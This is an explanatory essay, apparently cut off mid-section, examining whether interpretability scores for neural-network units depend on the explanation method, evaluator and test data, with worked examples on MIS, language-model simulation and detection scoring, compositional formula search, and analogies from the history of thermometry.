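# Can an interpretability score be a property of a neuron or feature, whatever method produced it?

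## How a unit is given an interpretability score

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing it through layers of simple computations. Each layer has many small parts, or units, and each unit produces a number, its activation, for any given input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what happens inside trained networks, often study units one at a time. They look for the inputs that activate a unit strongly and ask whether a person can recognise what those inputs share. An interpretability score is a number that measures how well a person can do this.

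A unit is whatever receives the score. In an image network, it is often a channel, a group of neurons that apply the same filter at every position in the image, and researchers average their activations into one number. In a language model, it may be a single neuron. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, while a weighted combination of neurons may respond to just one. Researchers train an extra network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to find such combinations. It rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions out of many, and each direction is a feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses SAEs with fewer than 60 features active at a time, including one with 131,000 features.

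Raw activations mean little to a reader, so an explanation method turns them into something a person or a model can use. The simplest method is to show exemplars, which are real images or passages from a dataset that strongly activate the unit. A feature visualisation is a synthetic image made by a program that adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation as high as it can. A verbal explanation is a short description written by a person or model, called the explainer.

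To attach a number to any of these, researchers hand the explanation to an evaluator, show it inputs that were not part of the explanation, and check how well it predicts the unit's activity on them. The result depends on four things, so the score has four arguments:

s(u; m, j, D)

Here u is the unit, m the explanation method, j the evaluator together with its task, and D the test data. For verbal explanations, m includes the explainer and the examples it uses. Changing m, j or D can change the score even when u stays the same.

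### The two-choice image task

For image networks, the usual test is a forced choice between two pictures, which Judy Borowski and colleagues introduced in 2021. In the version that later studies use, a participant sees nine pictures that activate the unit strongly, called positive explanations, and nine that activate it weakly, called negative explanations. The participant also sees two more pictures, called queries, one from each extreme, and has to pick the one that activates the unit more. They can do this by recognising either the positive pictures' common pattern in one query or the negative pictures' common pattern in the other. The unit's human score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 50%.

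Such experiments are slow. The dataset released with *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) contains more than 130,000 human responses but covers only 767 units from nine networks. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participant with a formula, which let them score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They call the result the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS).

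The formula needs a measure of how alike two pictures are. Zimmermann and colleagues use DreamSim, whose makers tuned it to match human judgements of likeness. DreamSim encodes each picture as a vector, and the similarity f of two pictures is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which lies between −1 and 1. The similarity of a query q to a set E of explanation pictures is the average over the set:

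s(q, E) = mean of f(q, e) over all pictures e in E

(This s takes two arguments and measures likeness. The s with four arguments is the score.) For each query, the formula then subtracts the similarity to the negative set E⁻ from the similarity to the positive set E⁺:

Δ₊ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)

Δ₋ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)

The strongly activating query q⁺ ought to have the larger difference. The probability that the evaluator chooses correctly is

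p = σ(α · (Δ₊ − Δ₋))

where σ is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The constant α sets how fast confidence grows with the difference. The MIS is the average of p over N = 20 tasks, each with its own queries and explanation pictures. It is therefore an average confidence, whereas the human score counts right answers: an evaluator that leans slightly the right way in all 20 tasks still gets a low MIS.

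In an example task with invented similarities, the strongly activating query has an average similarity of 0.62 to the positive pictures and 0.28 to the negative ones, so Δ₊ = 0.34. The weakly activating query has averages of 0.31 and 0.39, so Δ₋ = −0.08. The difference, Δ₊ − Δ₋, is 0.42, which is above zero, so the evaluator favours the correct picture. How strongly it does so depends on α, and the published formula has a problem with this part of the calculation.

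Zimmermann and colleagues give α = 0.16 and multiply the difference Δ₊ − Δ₋ by it in their printed formula. In the example this yields σ(0.16 × 0.42) = σ(0.067) ≈ 0.52, barely above chance. The highest possible score would be σ(0.16 × 4) ≈ 0.65, because Δ₊ − Δ₋ cannot exceed 4 when every similarity lies between −1 and 1. Yet in each of two networks, the 42 units with the highest MIS averaged 0.99, and the paper describes no rescaling of the similarities that would account for this. If α divides the difference instead, the example gives σ(0.42 / 0.16) = σ(2.625) ≈ 0.93, and a difference of about 0.74 is enough to reach 0.99. Division would fit the reported scores, but this is an inference from the arithmetic and the paper does not state it.

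The scaling can change which of two units scores higher, as well as the size of the scores. Suppose unit A has differences of 0.9 and 0 in two tasks, and unit B has 0.4 in both. With α as a multiplier, the sigmoid is almost a straight line, and A scores slightly higher, 0.518 to 0.516, because its average difference is higher. With α as a divisor, the sigmoid flattens out for large differences, so a difference of 0.9 adds little more to the score than one of 0.4, and B scores higher, 0.92 to 0.75.

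To choose the test pictures, Zimmermann and colleagues rank the training images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by how strongly they activate the unit, and keep the top 200 and the bottom 200. On each side, the 180 most extreme pictures serve as explanations, nine per task, and the remaining 20 serve as queries. A high MIS thus means that the formula separates very strong activation from very weak activation, but it gives no information about the large middle of the range. They also compute a version with less extreme queries, from the 2nd and 98th percentiles, which changes only D.

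In the four-argument notation, m is the display of exemplars, j is DreamSim with the formula, and D is the set of 20 query pairs. Replacing j with a person gives the human score, which the MIS tracks closely. Zimmermann and colleagues write that the MIS "is not a general property of a unit" and depends on the explanation method, m. They add that one can define a general score by aggregating the MIS over multiple explanation methods, but they do not specify which methods to include or how to combine them. Their earlier workshop version, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), suggested taking the maximum over the methods.

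In this literature, "aggregating" also commonly means combining the scores of many features into one figure for a whole SAE. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes this as the last step of current practice, after explaining and scoring. Zimmermann and colleagues instead propose aggregating across several methods to give each unit a single score.

### Explaining and predicting in language models

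The explanation of a unit in a language model is usually a sentence, so one model can write it and another can test it. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) established this approach at OpenAI. It used GPT-4 to write and evaluate explanations of neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 XL. The Decoder, an AI news site, summarises the procedure in three steps: explain, simulate and compare.

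Before the first step, the researchers ran 60,000 passages of 64 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one) through GPT-2 XL and recorded how strongly every neuron responded to every token. GPT-4 then received the five passages with the highest activations for a given neuron, along with the activations, and wrote a short explanation. In the second step, GPT-4 received only the explanation and some test passages, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token, a task called simulation. The third step measured the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall in perfect proportion and near 0 if the explanation doesn't help predict the activations. The Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* notes that Bills and colleagues also used ablation scoring, an interventional check that alters activations inside the model under study.

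OpenAI's own summary, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly.

Simulation takes a lot of computation, especially for SAEs, which can have millions of features. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, reported in July 2024 that simulation took about 24,000 prompt tokens for every five test examples, compared with fewer than 800 for the two alternative tasks it proposed. It also objected that simulation can score vague explanations too generously. Its example is a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad because it covers every case in which the feature is active (high recall) but also many in which it is not (low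 precision). An evaluator that marks every "stop" can still get a high correlation. The explanation "stop after don't" is too narrow, with high precision and low recall.

Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI treat an explanation as a classifier that should separate the passages that activate a feature from those that do not. They point out that activating passages make up less than 0.01% of the relevant text for any one feature, so knowing when a feature is off seems more important than predicting exactly how strongly it activates when it is on.

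Detection is the simplest test of this kind. The evaluator reads an explanation and a handful of passages, then predicts which passages activate the feature. EleutherAI sorted each feature's activating passages into ten bands by activation strength, took five from each band, and added 20 random passages that do not activate the feature. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on the activating passages and the accuracy on the others. Without this averaging, an evaluator that answered "yes" to all 70 passages would score 71% instead of 50%, the score expected from guessing.

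Fuzzing tests an explanation at the level of individual tokens. Every passage activates the feature and has some of its tokens marked, and the evaluator judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. EleutherAI took seven passages from each of the ten bands. In each band, it marked the activating tokens in five passages and randomly chosen non-activating tokens in the other two.

Detection and fuzzing catch different faults in an explanation. According to Paulo and colleagues, an explanation that names the right tokens but misses the context in which they matter can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. An explanation that identifies the right kind of passage but the wrong word within it can still do well on detection. The same explanation of the same feature can therefore get different scores on the two tasks, because the task is part of j.

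| Score | Explanation method m | Evaluator and task j | Test data D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human two-choice score | Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | A person picks the query with the higher activation | Query pairs from the two extremes |
| MIS | The same images | DreamSim and the sigmoid formula | 20 such pairs per unit |
| Simulation | A sentence, usually by a language model | A language model predicts activation token by token | Usually top-activating and random passages |
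| Detection | A sentence | A language model says which passages activate the unit | Activating passages of all strengths, and random ones |
| Fuzzing | A sentence | A language model says whether the marked tokens fit | Activating passages with right or wrong marks |

Even within one task, the score depends on the evaluator. EleutherAI found that detection and fuzzing scores for the same explanations changed with the size of the evaluating model.

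The test data matter at least as much. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticises most existing evaluations for testing explanations only on the inputs that activate a neuron most, which measures recall but not precision. The data also determine which units can have a score at all. When Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through a model with a 131,000-feature SAE, on average 15% of the features in a layer never activated, so there was nothing to explain. With text closer to the SAE's training data, the figure was 1%.

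### Good explanations and interpretable units

Researchers can use the same kind of score to compare explanations or to compare units. To compare explanations, they keep the unit fixed and look for the explanation that scores highest. *NeuronScope* (2026) does this with Score(E, D), which measures how well an explanation E fits a set D of activation data. To compare units, researchers keep the method fixed and rank the units by score, as Zimmermann and colleagues do with the MIS.

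The second reading is less secure, since a unit can score badly because its explanation is bad. OpenAI raised its scores by having GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples and revise its explanations based on how the neurons responded to them. More capable explainers also raised the average score, and human explanations were still better than GPT-4's. The neurons in GPT-2 were the same throughout, so the low scores partly reflected the explainer's ability.

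Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that scores poorly because of the kind of explanation used. The feature makes the model produce words associated with reputation. The inputs that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score is 0.6, where guessing would give 0.5. That score alone would make the feature seem obscure, even though its effect on the output is easy to describe.

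A high score can mislead too, because some test items are easy without any explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists a measure for use with human evaluators called explanation utility, which is the probability of a correct prediction with the explanation minus the probability without it. If people get 90% of the items right with an explanation and 80% without, its utility is 10 percentage points. A high score also doesn't show that the explanation is true of the unit in general. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-4 explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons more strictly, by checking whether each neuron activates on all and only the texts that refer to the stated concept. Even the most confident explanations fell well short of that standard.

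### Three senses of "method-independent"

People who call a unit interpretable are usually describing the unit itself. A score fits that usage if it is independent of the explanation method, and "independent" can mean three things here.

A score is **independent by definition** if its definition names no explanation method, so m drops out and leaves s(u; j, D). A score computed directly from a unit's activations would qualify. So would the highest score across all possible methods, but the highest across three chosen methods would not, because the choice of those three is part of the definition. Current definitions often name the method. For example, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) defines a feature's interpretability as how well a person can predict where it will activate in a new image, given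 a feature visualisation and importance maps.

A score has **independence of value** if every method gives the same number, even if the score's definition mentions a method: s(u; m, j, D) = s(u; m′, j, D) for any two methods m and m′. This is a strong requirement, and the MIS does not appear to meet it. With exemplars, the 835 networks had average scores between about 0.80 and 0.91. When Zimmermann and colleagues used feature visualisations instead, with the same formula, the networks they tested averaged roughly 0.55 to 0.70.

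**Independence of order** holds when every method ranks the units in the same way, even if the scores differ. If u scores higher than v under method m, it also scores higher under m′. Suppose that exemplars give three channels scores of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.80, and that feature visualisations give them 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60. The scores differ, but the order is the same. If feature visualisations had given the second channel 0.75, it would have ranked first under that method, and which channel is the most interpretable would depend on the method chosen.

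If units get the same scores under every method, they also rank in the same order under every method. The example shows that the reverse does not hold. A researcher can always define the score with a formula that leaves out the method m, but that guarantees neither the same scores nor the same order, because the scores people obtain from exemplars, synthetic images and sentences may still disagree with one another and with the formula.

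All three senses hold j and D fixed, so a score can be independent of the explanation method and still depend on which model does the evaluating and on whether the test images come from the middle or the ends of the unit's activation range.

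## The view that a score belongs to the unit and the method together

Suppose researchers score two channels of an image network in the two-choice task. They score each channel twice, with the same evaluator and the same queries, but show exemplars the first time and feature visualisations the second. The scores are invented:

| | Exemplars | Feature visualisations |
|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0.95 | 0.55 |
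| Unit B | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With exemplars, A is the more interpretable unit. With feature visualisations, the evaluator does barely better than guessing on A, and B scores higher. Which unit is more interpretable therefore depends on the method. Averaging the scores doesn't rank the units either, because both average 0.75.

On the relational view, a score describes a unit and a method together, much as a distance describes two places. The score s(u; m, j, D) has a value only when all four arguments are specified, so there is no score without a method m. Zimmermann and colleagues accept this for the MIS, though they think several methods together could yield a general score.

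Researchers often describe interpretability as a property of the unit alone, even when their measurements also depend on the method. The human dataset released with *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* covers several explanation methods, yet the paper refers to "a unit's interpretability" as though it were the same for all of them. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes automated scoring as a way to quantify whether features respond to coherent, singular concepts, although the score also depends on how good the explanation is.

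The order-reversal argument still allows some comparisons that don't name a method. Suppose a third unit, C, scores 0.98 with exemplars and 0.80 with feature visualisations, beating A and B under both methods. We can then say "C is more interpretable than A" without naming either method, at least until a third method reverses the order. The three units still have no single ranking, because the two methods order A and B differently.

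### Interpretable to whom

Much of the older argument for a relational view concerns whole machine-learning systems and the people who deal with them. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) defines interpretability as how far an agent gains, and can use, the information in a system's explanations and the information the system provides about its workings and training data. The paper distinguishes six roles: creators, operators, executors (who make decisions using the system), decision-subjects, data-subjects and examiners. In its loan example, an applicant may want to know how to get a lower risk score, while the lender may worry that an applicant who understands the system too well could game it.

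Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks*, argue that intelligibility, their umbrella term for interpretability and related concepts, depends on people's goals and is not a property of a model in isolation. They describe three kinds. Someone affected by a system needs to know how a different input would have changed the output. A user needs to know what the system is for and when it works. An engineer needs to know the internal process well enough to change it.

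The same system can pass one of these standards and fail another. Zhou and Danks give the example of knowing that a system computes x² − y² without knowing which of infinitely many algorithms it uses. It might square both numbers and subtract, or multiply x + y by x − y. Knowing the function is enough for someone who only controls the inputs, but an engineer who has to repair the system needs to know the algorithm. Zhou and Danks think deep networks can be intelligible in the first way but almost never in the way the engineer needs.

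This claim goes further than the four-argument notation, which treats interpretability as one quantity with adjustable settings. Zhou and Danks explicitly reject the hope that one notion with a few free parameters would be enough. *Explanation for Whom?* (2026) similarly argues that faithfulness, sparsity and stability describe how an explanation relates to a model, but give little information about the question someone wanted answered.

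In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) apply the idea to a network's internal representations, which brings it closer to single units. For them, a representation is interpretable only if the human who receives it can understand it. The concept "intraepithelial", for example, may be essential for explaining a prediction to a doctor but gibberish to a patient. Their formal definition of the learning problem therefore includes "a specific human stakeholder" with whom the machine must be able to communicate.

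These arguments mostly support the view that interpretability depends on the reader, who is part of j, or on the reader's purpose. They give less direct support for dependence on m. What a reader learns depends on what they are shown, which is why Tomsett and colleagues include the explanation in their definition. But someone could accept that doctors and patients differ as readers and still expect every method to rank units in the same order for a given doctor.

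In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Morcos and Leavitt (2020) argue that researchers too often assume, without checking, that a method faithfully represents meaningful properties of the model. Their clearest example is the saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to the network's output. They review tests in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced all of a network's trained parameters with random ones and found that many saliency methods produced nearly the same maps as before. In many cases the maps also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without using any information about the network.

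A method like that could look convincing while revealing very little about the model, so there is reason to distrust a score until someone has checked the method behind it. This isn't quite an argument for the relational view, because Morcos and Leavitt want methods that do reveal properties of the model, and so assume it has such properties.

### A relation can be a fact

A score can depend on the method without being a matter of opinion, just as solubility depends on the solvent. Table salt dissolves readily in water and hardly at all in hexane, a liquid found in petrol. Naphthalene, the substance in old-fashioned mothballs, does the opposite. The question of which is more soluble has no answer until someone names the solvent, but then it has a definite answer that a chemist can get wrong. Salt in a sealed jar is soluble in water even if nobody ever tests it.

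An interpretability score can be objective in the same way. A given evaluator who has seen certain exemplars picks the right query for unit A at some rate, and that rate is a fact about what happens in the test. Zhou and Danks allow for this by distinguishing whether a system is intelligible to someone from whether that person believes it is. Marconato and colleagues call interpretability "inherently subjective", but their own example doesn't require so strong a word, because one can find out whether a particular patient understands "intraepithelial" by asking a few questions.

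A false explanation can still get a high objective score. Zhou and Danks accept that false statements sometimes increase intelligibility, because a simplification can help people reach their goals if it fails only in situations they never encounter. Similarly, if a unit responds to fur, and the only furry things in the test images are dogs, the sentence "this unit responds to dogs" will score very well. That score depends on the sentence, the evaluator and the images, and it would fall if the images included cats.

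### The thermometer objection

The best objection to the relational view is that every measurement uses an instrument. A nurse's reading of 38 °C depends on the thermometer as well as the patient, but nobody concludes that the fever belongs to both. If needing an instrument made a property relational, no measurable property would belong to anything on its own. The presence of m in the formula therefore does little to show that a score belongs to the unit and the method together.

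A defender of the relational view can reply that a unit's interpretability shows only when someone tries to understand the unit, which requires some explanation. The explanation is therefore part of the process, as water is when salt dissolves in it. A thermometer has no such role in the effects of temperature, since a hot stone melts ice whether or not anyone measures how hot it is.

This is a good reply, but it doesn't settle whether m can be dropped. If substances had the same order of solubility in every solvent, chemists could say that salt was more soluble than naphthalene without naming a solvent. So whether explanations are more like solvents or thermometers, it matters a great deal whether the methods agree.

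The American physicist Percy Bridgman faced a similar problem when he created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before. Every existing gauge failed at those pressures, so he had to devise a series of new ones, which raised the question of whether they all measured the same thing. In a 1927 book, he argued that a concept means nothing more than the operations used to measure it, so two sets of operations give two concepts. This view became known as operationalism. As Tal (2013) explains in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing pulses of light would strictly be "length-1" and "length-2". By the same reasoning, exemplars and feature visualisations would measure two kinds of interpretability that share a name.

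Most philosophers came to think operationalism went too far, and two of the objections in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) apply directly to interpretability scores. Donald Gillies pointed out that if a method defines what it measures, there is no point in asking whether the method is valid. Zimmermann and colleagues compared the MIS with human scores to see whether it was a good measure, but a strict operationalist could only report that two different quantities rise and fall together. Carl Hempel objected that concepts would multiply without end. For example, three explanation methods, four evaluators and five test sets would give 60 kinds of interpretability.

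Bridgman later conceded that his slogan went too far when taken out of context. A more modest idea survives, that researchers should show that two methods measure the same thing before assuming they do. Bridgman let scientists use one name for what two operations measured if both gave the same results, within experimental error, wherever both could be applied. Even then, he thought the agreement gave only a practical reason to share the name.

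His condition requires some overlap, and interpretability scores often have none. A channel in an image network may have an MIS of 0.9, and a neuron in a language model may have a simulation score of 0.9, but the MIS is an average confidence and the simulation score is a correlation. Unless someone scores the same units both ways, we can't conclude anything from the matching values.

### How thermometers came to agree

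Early thermometers disagreed too. The philosopher Hasok Chang tells their history in a book of 2004, and NYU's course notes on *Inventing Temperature* reproduce his tables. With all instruments set to 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, those filled with different liquids gave different readings in between:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
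| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The three liquids give different values, but at these points all three would show the same bath to be the hotter of two. Scores from exemplars and feature visualisations could likewise rank units in the same order, even though their averages differ.

Water contracts as it warms from 0 to about 4 °C, so a water thermometer would show a bath at 4 °C as colder than one at 0 °C. This makes water a bad thermometer liquid, but nobody gives up on temperature because of it. Someone who believes in method-independent interpretability could similarly say that feature visualisations may be a bad instrument for comparing units A and B, but they would need some way to tell which instrument is bad, and nobody can look up a unit's true interpretability to check.

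Physicists could not look up true temperatures either. In a work of 1772, Jean-André De Luc mixed hot and cold water in known amounts and calculated what the temperature of the mixture should be. When the calculation gave 40 degrees, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so mercury seemed best. However, he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. John Dalton objected that until someone settled that point, the mixtures were of little use.

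Henri Victor Regnault found a test in the 1840s that needed almost no theory of heat. He required thermometers of the same type to agree with one another, a condition called comparability. Mercury thermometers failed at high temperatures. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, two mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass read 360.5 °C and 354 °C. Air thermometers stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 °C, even when Regnault filled them with air at different densities, so he chose air for high temperatures.

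Researchers can apply the same test to explanation methods by drawing a fresh set of exemplars for a unit, or generating new feature visualisations from different starting points, and checking whether the score changes. If a method gives different scores when repeated on the same unit, it can't be used to show that another method is wrong.

Regnault was lucky that air thermometers passed his comparability test and mercury thermometers failed. The NYU notes raise the possibility that several types of thermometer could each pass the test and still differ from one another. Similarly, unit A could score close to 0.95 with every new set of exemplars and close to 0.55 with every new set of visualisations. Chang's principle of single value is that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. He regards this as an assumption that neither logic nor experience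 can prove. If interpretability belonged to the unit alone, then by this principle at least one of A's two scores would have to be wrong, and comparability would not show which.

### The test this gives

To test the relational view, researchers would score the same units under several methods, keeping j and D fixed, and repeat each method with fresh material. They would compare the disagreement between methods with the disagreement within each one. If the methods rank the units in the same order, apart from differences that repetition alone produces, m can be dropped for ranking, though the scores may still need converting from one method to another. If each method gives consistent results when repeated but the methods rank the units differently, the relational view is right about those methods. If the methods don't give consistent results when repeated, researchers can't use this experiment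 to test the view.

Agreement between methods would also need interpretation, because two methods can give the same number while measuring different things. *Operationism again* gives the example of a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly that both read 37. Agreement across many units would be harder to dismiss as coincidence, but it could still arise if the test queries for some units are easy to answer without any explanation, since every method would then give those units high scores.

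People could check temperature measurements against other evidence. The English potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank, and his conversion to ordinary degrees put his air furnace at 21,877 °F. The chemist John Frederic Daniell could argue that some of Wedgwood's figures were far too high because chemists who had lost silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it reaches a bright red heat. For units, comparable evidence might come from tasks outside the scoring procedure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests asking people to use explanations to find the cause of a model's error or to propose a fix. If the units that score well under every method were also the ones that help with such work, that would be a reason to think the scores track something in the units.

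Chang describes how temperature measurement improved gradually, as better instruments sharpened the concept of temperature and the sharper concept led to better instruments. Tal doubts that this will work for everything people measure. His example is well-being questionnaires, whose validity depends partly on ethical questions about what should count as well-being, and the same questionnaire may not suit everyone. Interpretability may be more like well-being than temperature, since Zhou and Danks's engineer and user want different things from an explanation. More careful measurement could make each method's scores more consistent without making the methods agree more with each other.

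## The view that the best possible explanation fixes a unit's score

Two explanation methods can disagree about a unit because one of them has found a better explanation, just as GPT-4's revised explanations of GPT-2's neurons outscored its first ones. On this view, the score from any one method is only a lower bound. The unit's own score is the highest that any explanation could achieve:

I*(u) = max of s(e, u), over all explanations e in L with length at most n

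Here s(e, u) is the score the evaluator gets on unit u with explanation e, L is the language that explanations must use, and n is the greatest length allowed. The evaluator j and the test data D stay fixed. I* has a value even if nobody has found the best explanation, and the score of any allowed explanation is a lower bound on it. I* also doesn't depend on whether the best explanation came from a person, GPT-4 or a lucky guess.

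The method m includes both the procedure that finds an explanation and the form the explanation takes. Taking the maximum removes the score's dependence on the procedure, but the score still depends on the form through L. If L contains only sentences, it excludes sets of nine exemplars, so a score from exemplars doesn't bound I*. A researcher could define another maximum over all sets of nine pictures, and the two maxima might rank units differently. Likewise, the highest score from a few existing methods is a lower bound on I* only if L includes the explanations from all of them.

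### Checking every formula

Nobody can check every English sentence, but some languages are small enough to search completely. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, explained neurons in an image network with logical formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The concepts come from Broden, a collection of images with labels for the scenes, objects, parts and colours at each pixel. To score a formula, the researchers enlarge the neuron's activation map to the size of the image and mark the 0.5% of pixels in the whole dataset where activation is highest. They then calculate the intersection over union (IoU):

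IoU = (pixels both marked and covered by the formula) / (pixels marked, covered or both)

The IoU is 1 if the formula covers exactly the marked pixels and 0 if it covers none of them. The labels and the IoU calculation together serve as the evaluator, because nobody reads the formula to make predictions.

Mu and Andreas looked for the best formula with beam search. They scored each concept on its own, kept the ten best, extended each with one more concept, kept the ten best results, and so on. This is fast, but it discards any formula that scores poorly at an early step, even if adding more concepts would have made it the best one. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) later refined the method and proved that its search finds the best formula inside the beam, but left open whether a better one lay outside it.

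La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed an algorithm that always finds the best formula. They allowed up to three different concepts, added one at a time with OR, AND or AND NOT. With Broden's 1,198 concepts, this gives about 15 billion formulas. The algorithm avoids scoring nearly all of them:

1. For each unfinished formula, it calculates an upper and a lower limit on the best IoU that any extension of the formula could reach.
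2. It extends the formula with the highest upper limit, using every concept and connective allowed.
3. It discards any formula whose upper limit is below the highest lower limit found so far.
4. It calculates the exact IoU of the finished formulas that survive, and stops when no remaining formula could beat the best.

The upper limit is never too low, so the algorithm can't discard the best formula by mistake. Pixels with only one label make the limits tighter, because the algorithm can calculate exactly how each connective affects them. It has to estimate the effect where labels overlap. On units from ResNet18, an image network, the algorithm calculated the exact IoU of only 47 formulas per unit on average. It took about 96 minutes per unit, slightly less than ordinary beam search.

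La Rosa and Gilpin then compared these optimal formulas with those found by a beam search that kept five formulas at each step. The averages below include only the units for which the two searches gave different formulas.

| Network | Beam search differed from the optimum | Mean IoU, beam search | Mean IoU, optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
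| DenseNet161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The losses are small, about 5 to 7% of the score, and some of the differences do not lower it. In 27% of the DenseNet161 cases, for example, the two formulas had the same IoU. The percentages also apply to a dataset with many overlapping labels, where beam search performs worst.

Small losses can still change which unit ranks higher. In ResNet18, beam search gave unit 92 an IoU of 0.0440 and unit 39 an IoU of 0.0435. Using the optimal formula for each unit left unit 92's score unchanged but raised unit 39's to 0.0466, so the original order was an artifact of the search. For unit 56, beam search found "(table AND dining room) OR lamp", at 0.0451, while the optimum was "(table OR chair) AND dining room", at 0.0508. Beam search probably dropped "table OR chair" early because it covers tables and chairs in every kind of room.

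Different explanations can share the maximum score, so the maximum can fix a unit's score without fixing its explanation. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room" and the optimal algorithm returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The formulas differ only on images that show a ball pit in a dining room, which only the second covers. The dataset has no such images, so both formulas have the same IoU.

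### Why every unit could score 1

The results so far depend on a limit of three concepts. To see what happens without a limit, suppose a unit fires on 100 images: 60 of the 80 dog images in a collection, 30 of the 50 cat images, and 10 others. No image contains both a dog and a cat, and the IoU now counts whole images instead of pixels.

- "Dog" covers 80 images, 60 of which activate the unit. The union is 100 + 80 − 60 = 120, so the IoU is 60/120 = 0.50.
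- "Dog or cat" covers 130 images, 90 of which activate the unit. The union is 100 + 130 − 90 = 140, so the IoU is 90/140 ≈ 0.64.
- A list of the 100 images covers exactly those images, so the IoU is 100/100 = 1.

The same method gives any unit a perfect score if L allows lists of any length, so the score can't distinguish between units. La Rosa and Gilpin note that the highest reachable IoU would converge to 1 if explanations could be arbitrarily long. Real scores do rise with length, though more slowly than in the example. Mu and Andreas found that the mean IoU in their image network rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. For one unit, the best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of length ten raised this to 0.17 and showed that the unit responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. In their language network, scores were still rising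 past length 30.

The list would fail on new test images because it contains none of them, but a very long explanation could still pass. The network calculates the unit's activation by a finite procedure, and anyone could write out that procedure, with all its parameters, as an explanation that is right about every image. A computer could use this explanation but a human evaluator couldn't, so the choice of j also matters.

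I* therefore has a definite and useful value only once someone has chosen L, n, j and D. Those choices can change which of two units scores higher. Suppose a second unit responds to cars, scores 0.55 with "car" and does no better with any longer formula. It scores higher than the first unit if n = 1 (0.55 to 0.50) but lower if n = 2 (0.55 to 0.64). Adding the word "pet" to L, to cover dogs and cats together, would put the first unit ahead even at n = 1.

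Real vocabularies have gaps like this. Mu and Andreas describe a unit that responds to vertical rails, a concept missing from Broden's labels. Its three-concept formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". A single label for vertical rails might have done better, so the strange formula and its low score partly reflect which concepts the dataset's creators chose to label.

A restricted language doesn't have to lower scores much. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a language model describe SAE features in a small formal language that can specify exact strings, all forms of a word, or categories such as colours, and can combine these or limit them to a context. The descriptions had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 and 55 for two common ways of generating prose, and they scored about as well. A test with a 5% margin showed they were no worse than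 prose for all three SAEs on one score, but for only one SAE on detection.

Boggust and colleagues also generated descriptions repeatedly from different samples of a feature's activating text. They got identical descriptions 33.6% of the time with the formal language, and 12.2% and 0% with the prose methods. With a smaller L, the description depends less on which examples the explainer happens to see. It still depends on them a lot, so we can't assume that a single run found the best description in the language.

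### Charging for length

Instead of setting a strict limit n, a researcher can subtract a penalty for length and look for the explanation with the highest value of

s(e, u) − λ · |e|

where |e| is the length of the explanation and λ is the price of each extra item. In the dog and cat example, let "dog" have length 1, "dog or cat" length 2 and the list length 100. "Dog or cat" wins if λ is between about 0.004 and 0.14. Below that range the list wins, and above it "dog" does. The penalty rules out the list without a strict limit, but someone still has to choose λ. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026), which is about systems that learn short programs to explain what they observe, has a similar constant: it multiplies the error by a number greater than 1 for each extra step in the program.

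Description-length theory offers a way to avoid choosing λ. Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle, from 1978, measures both the explanation and its errors in bits. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives the standard two-part form:

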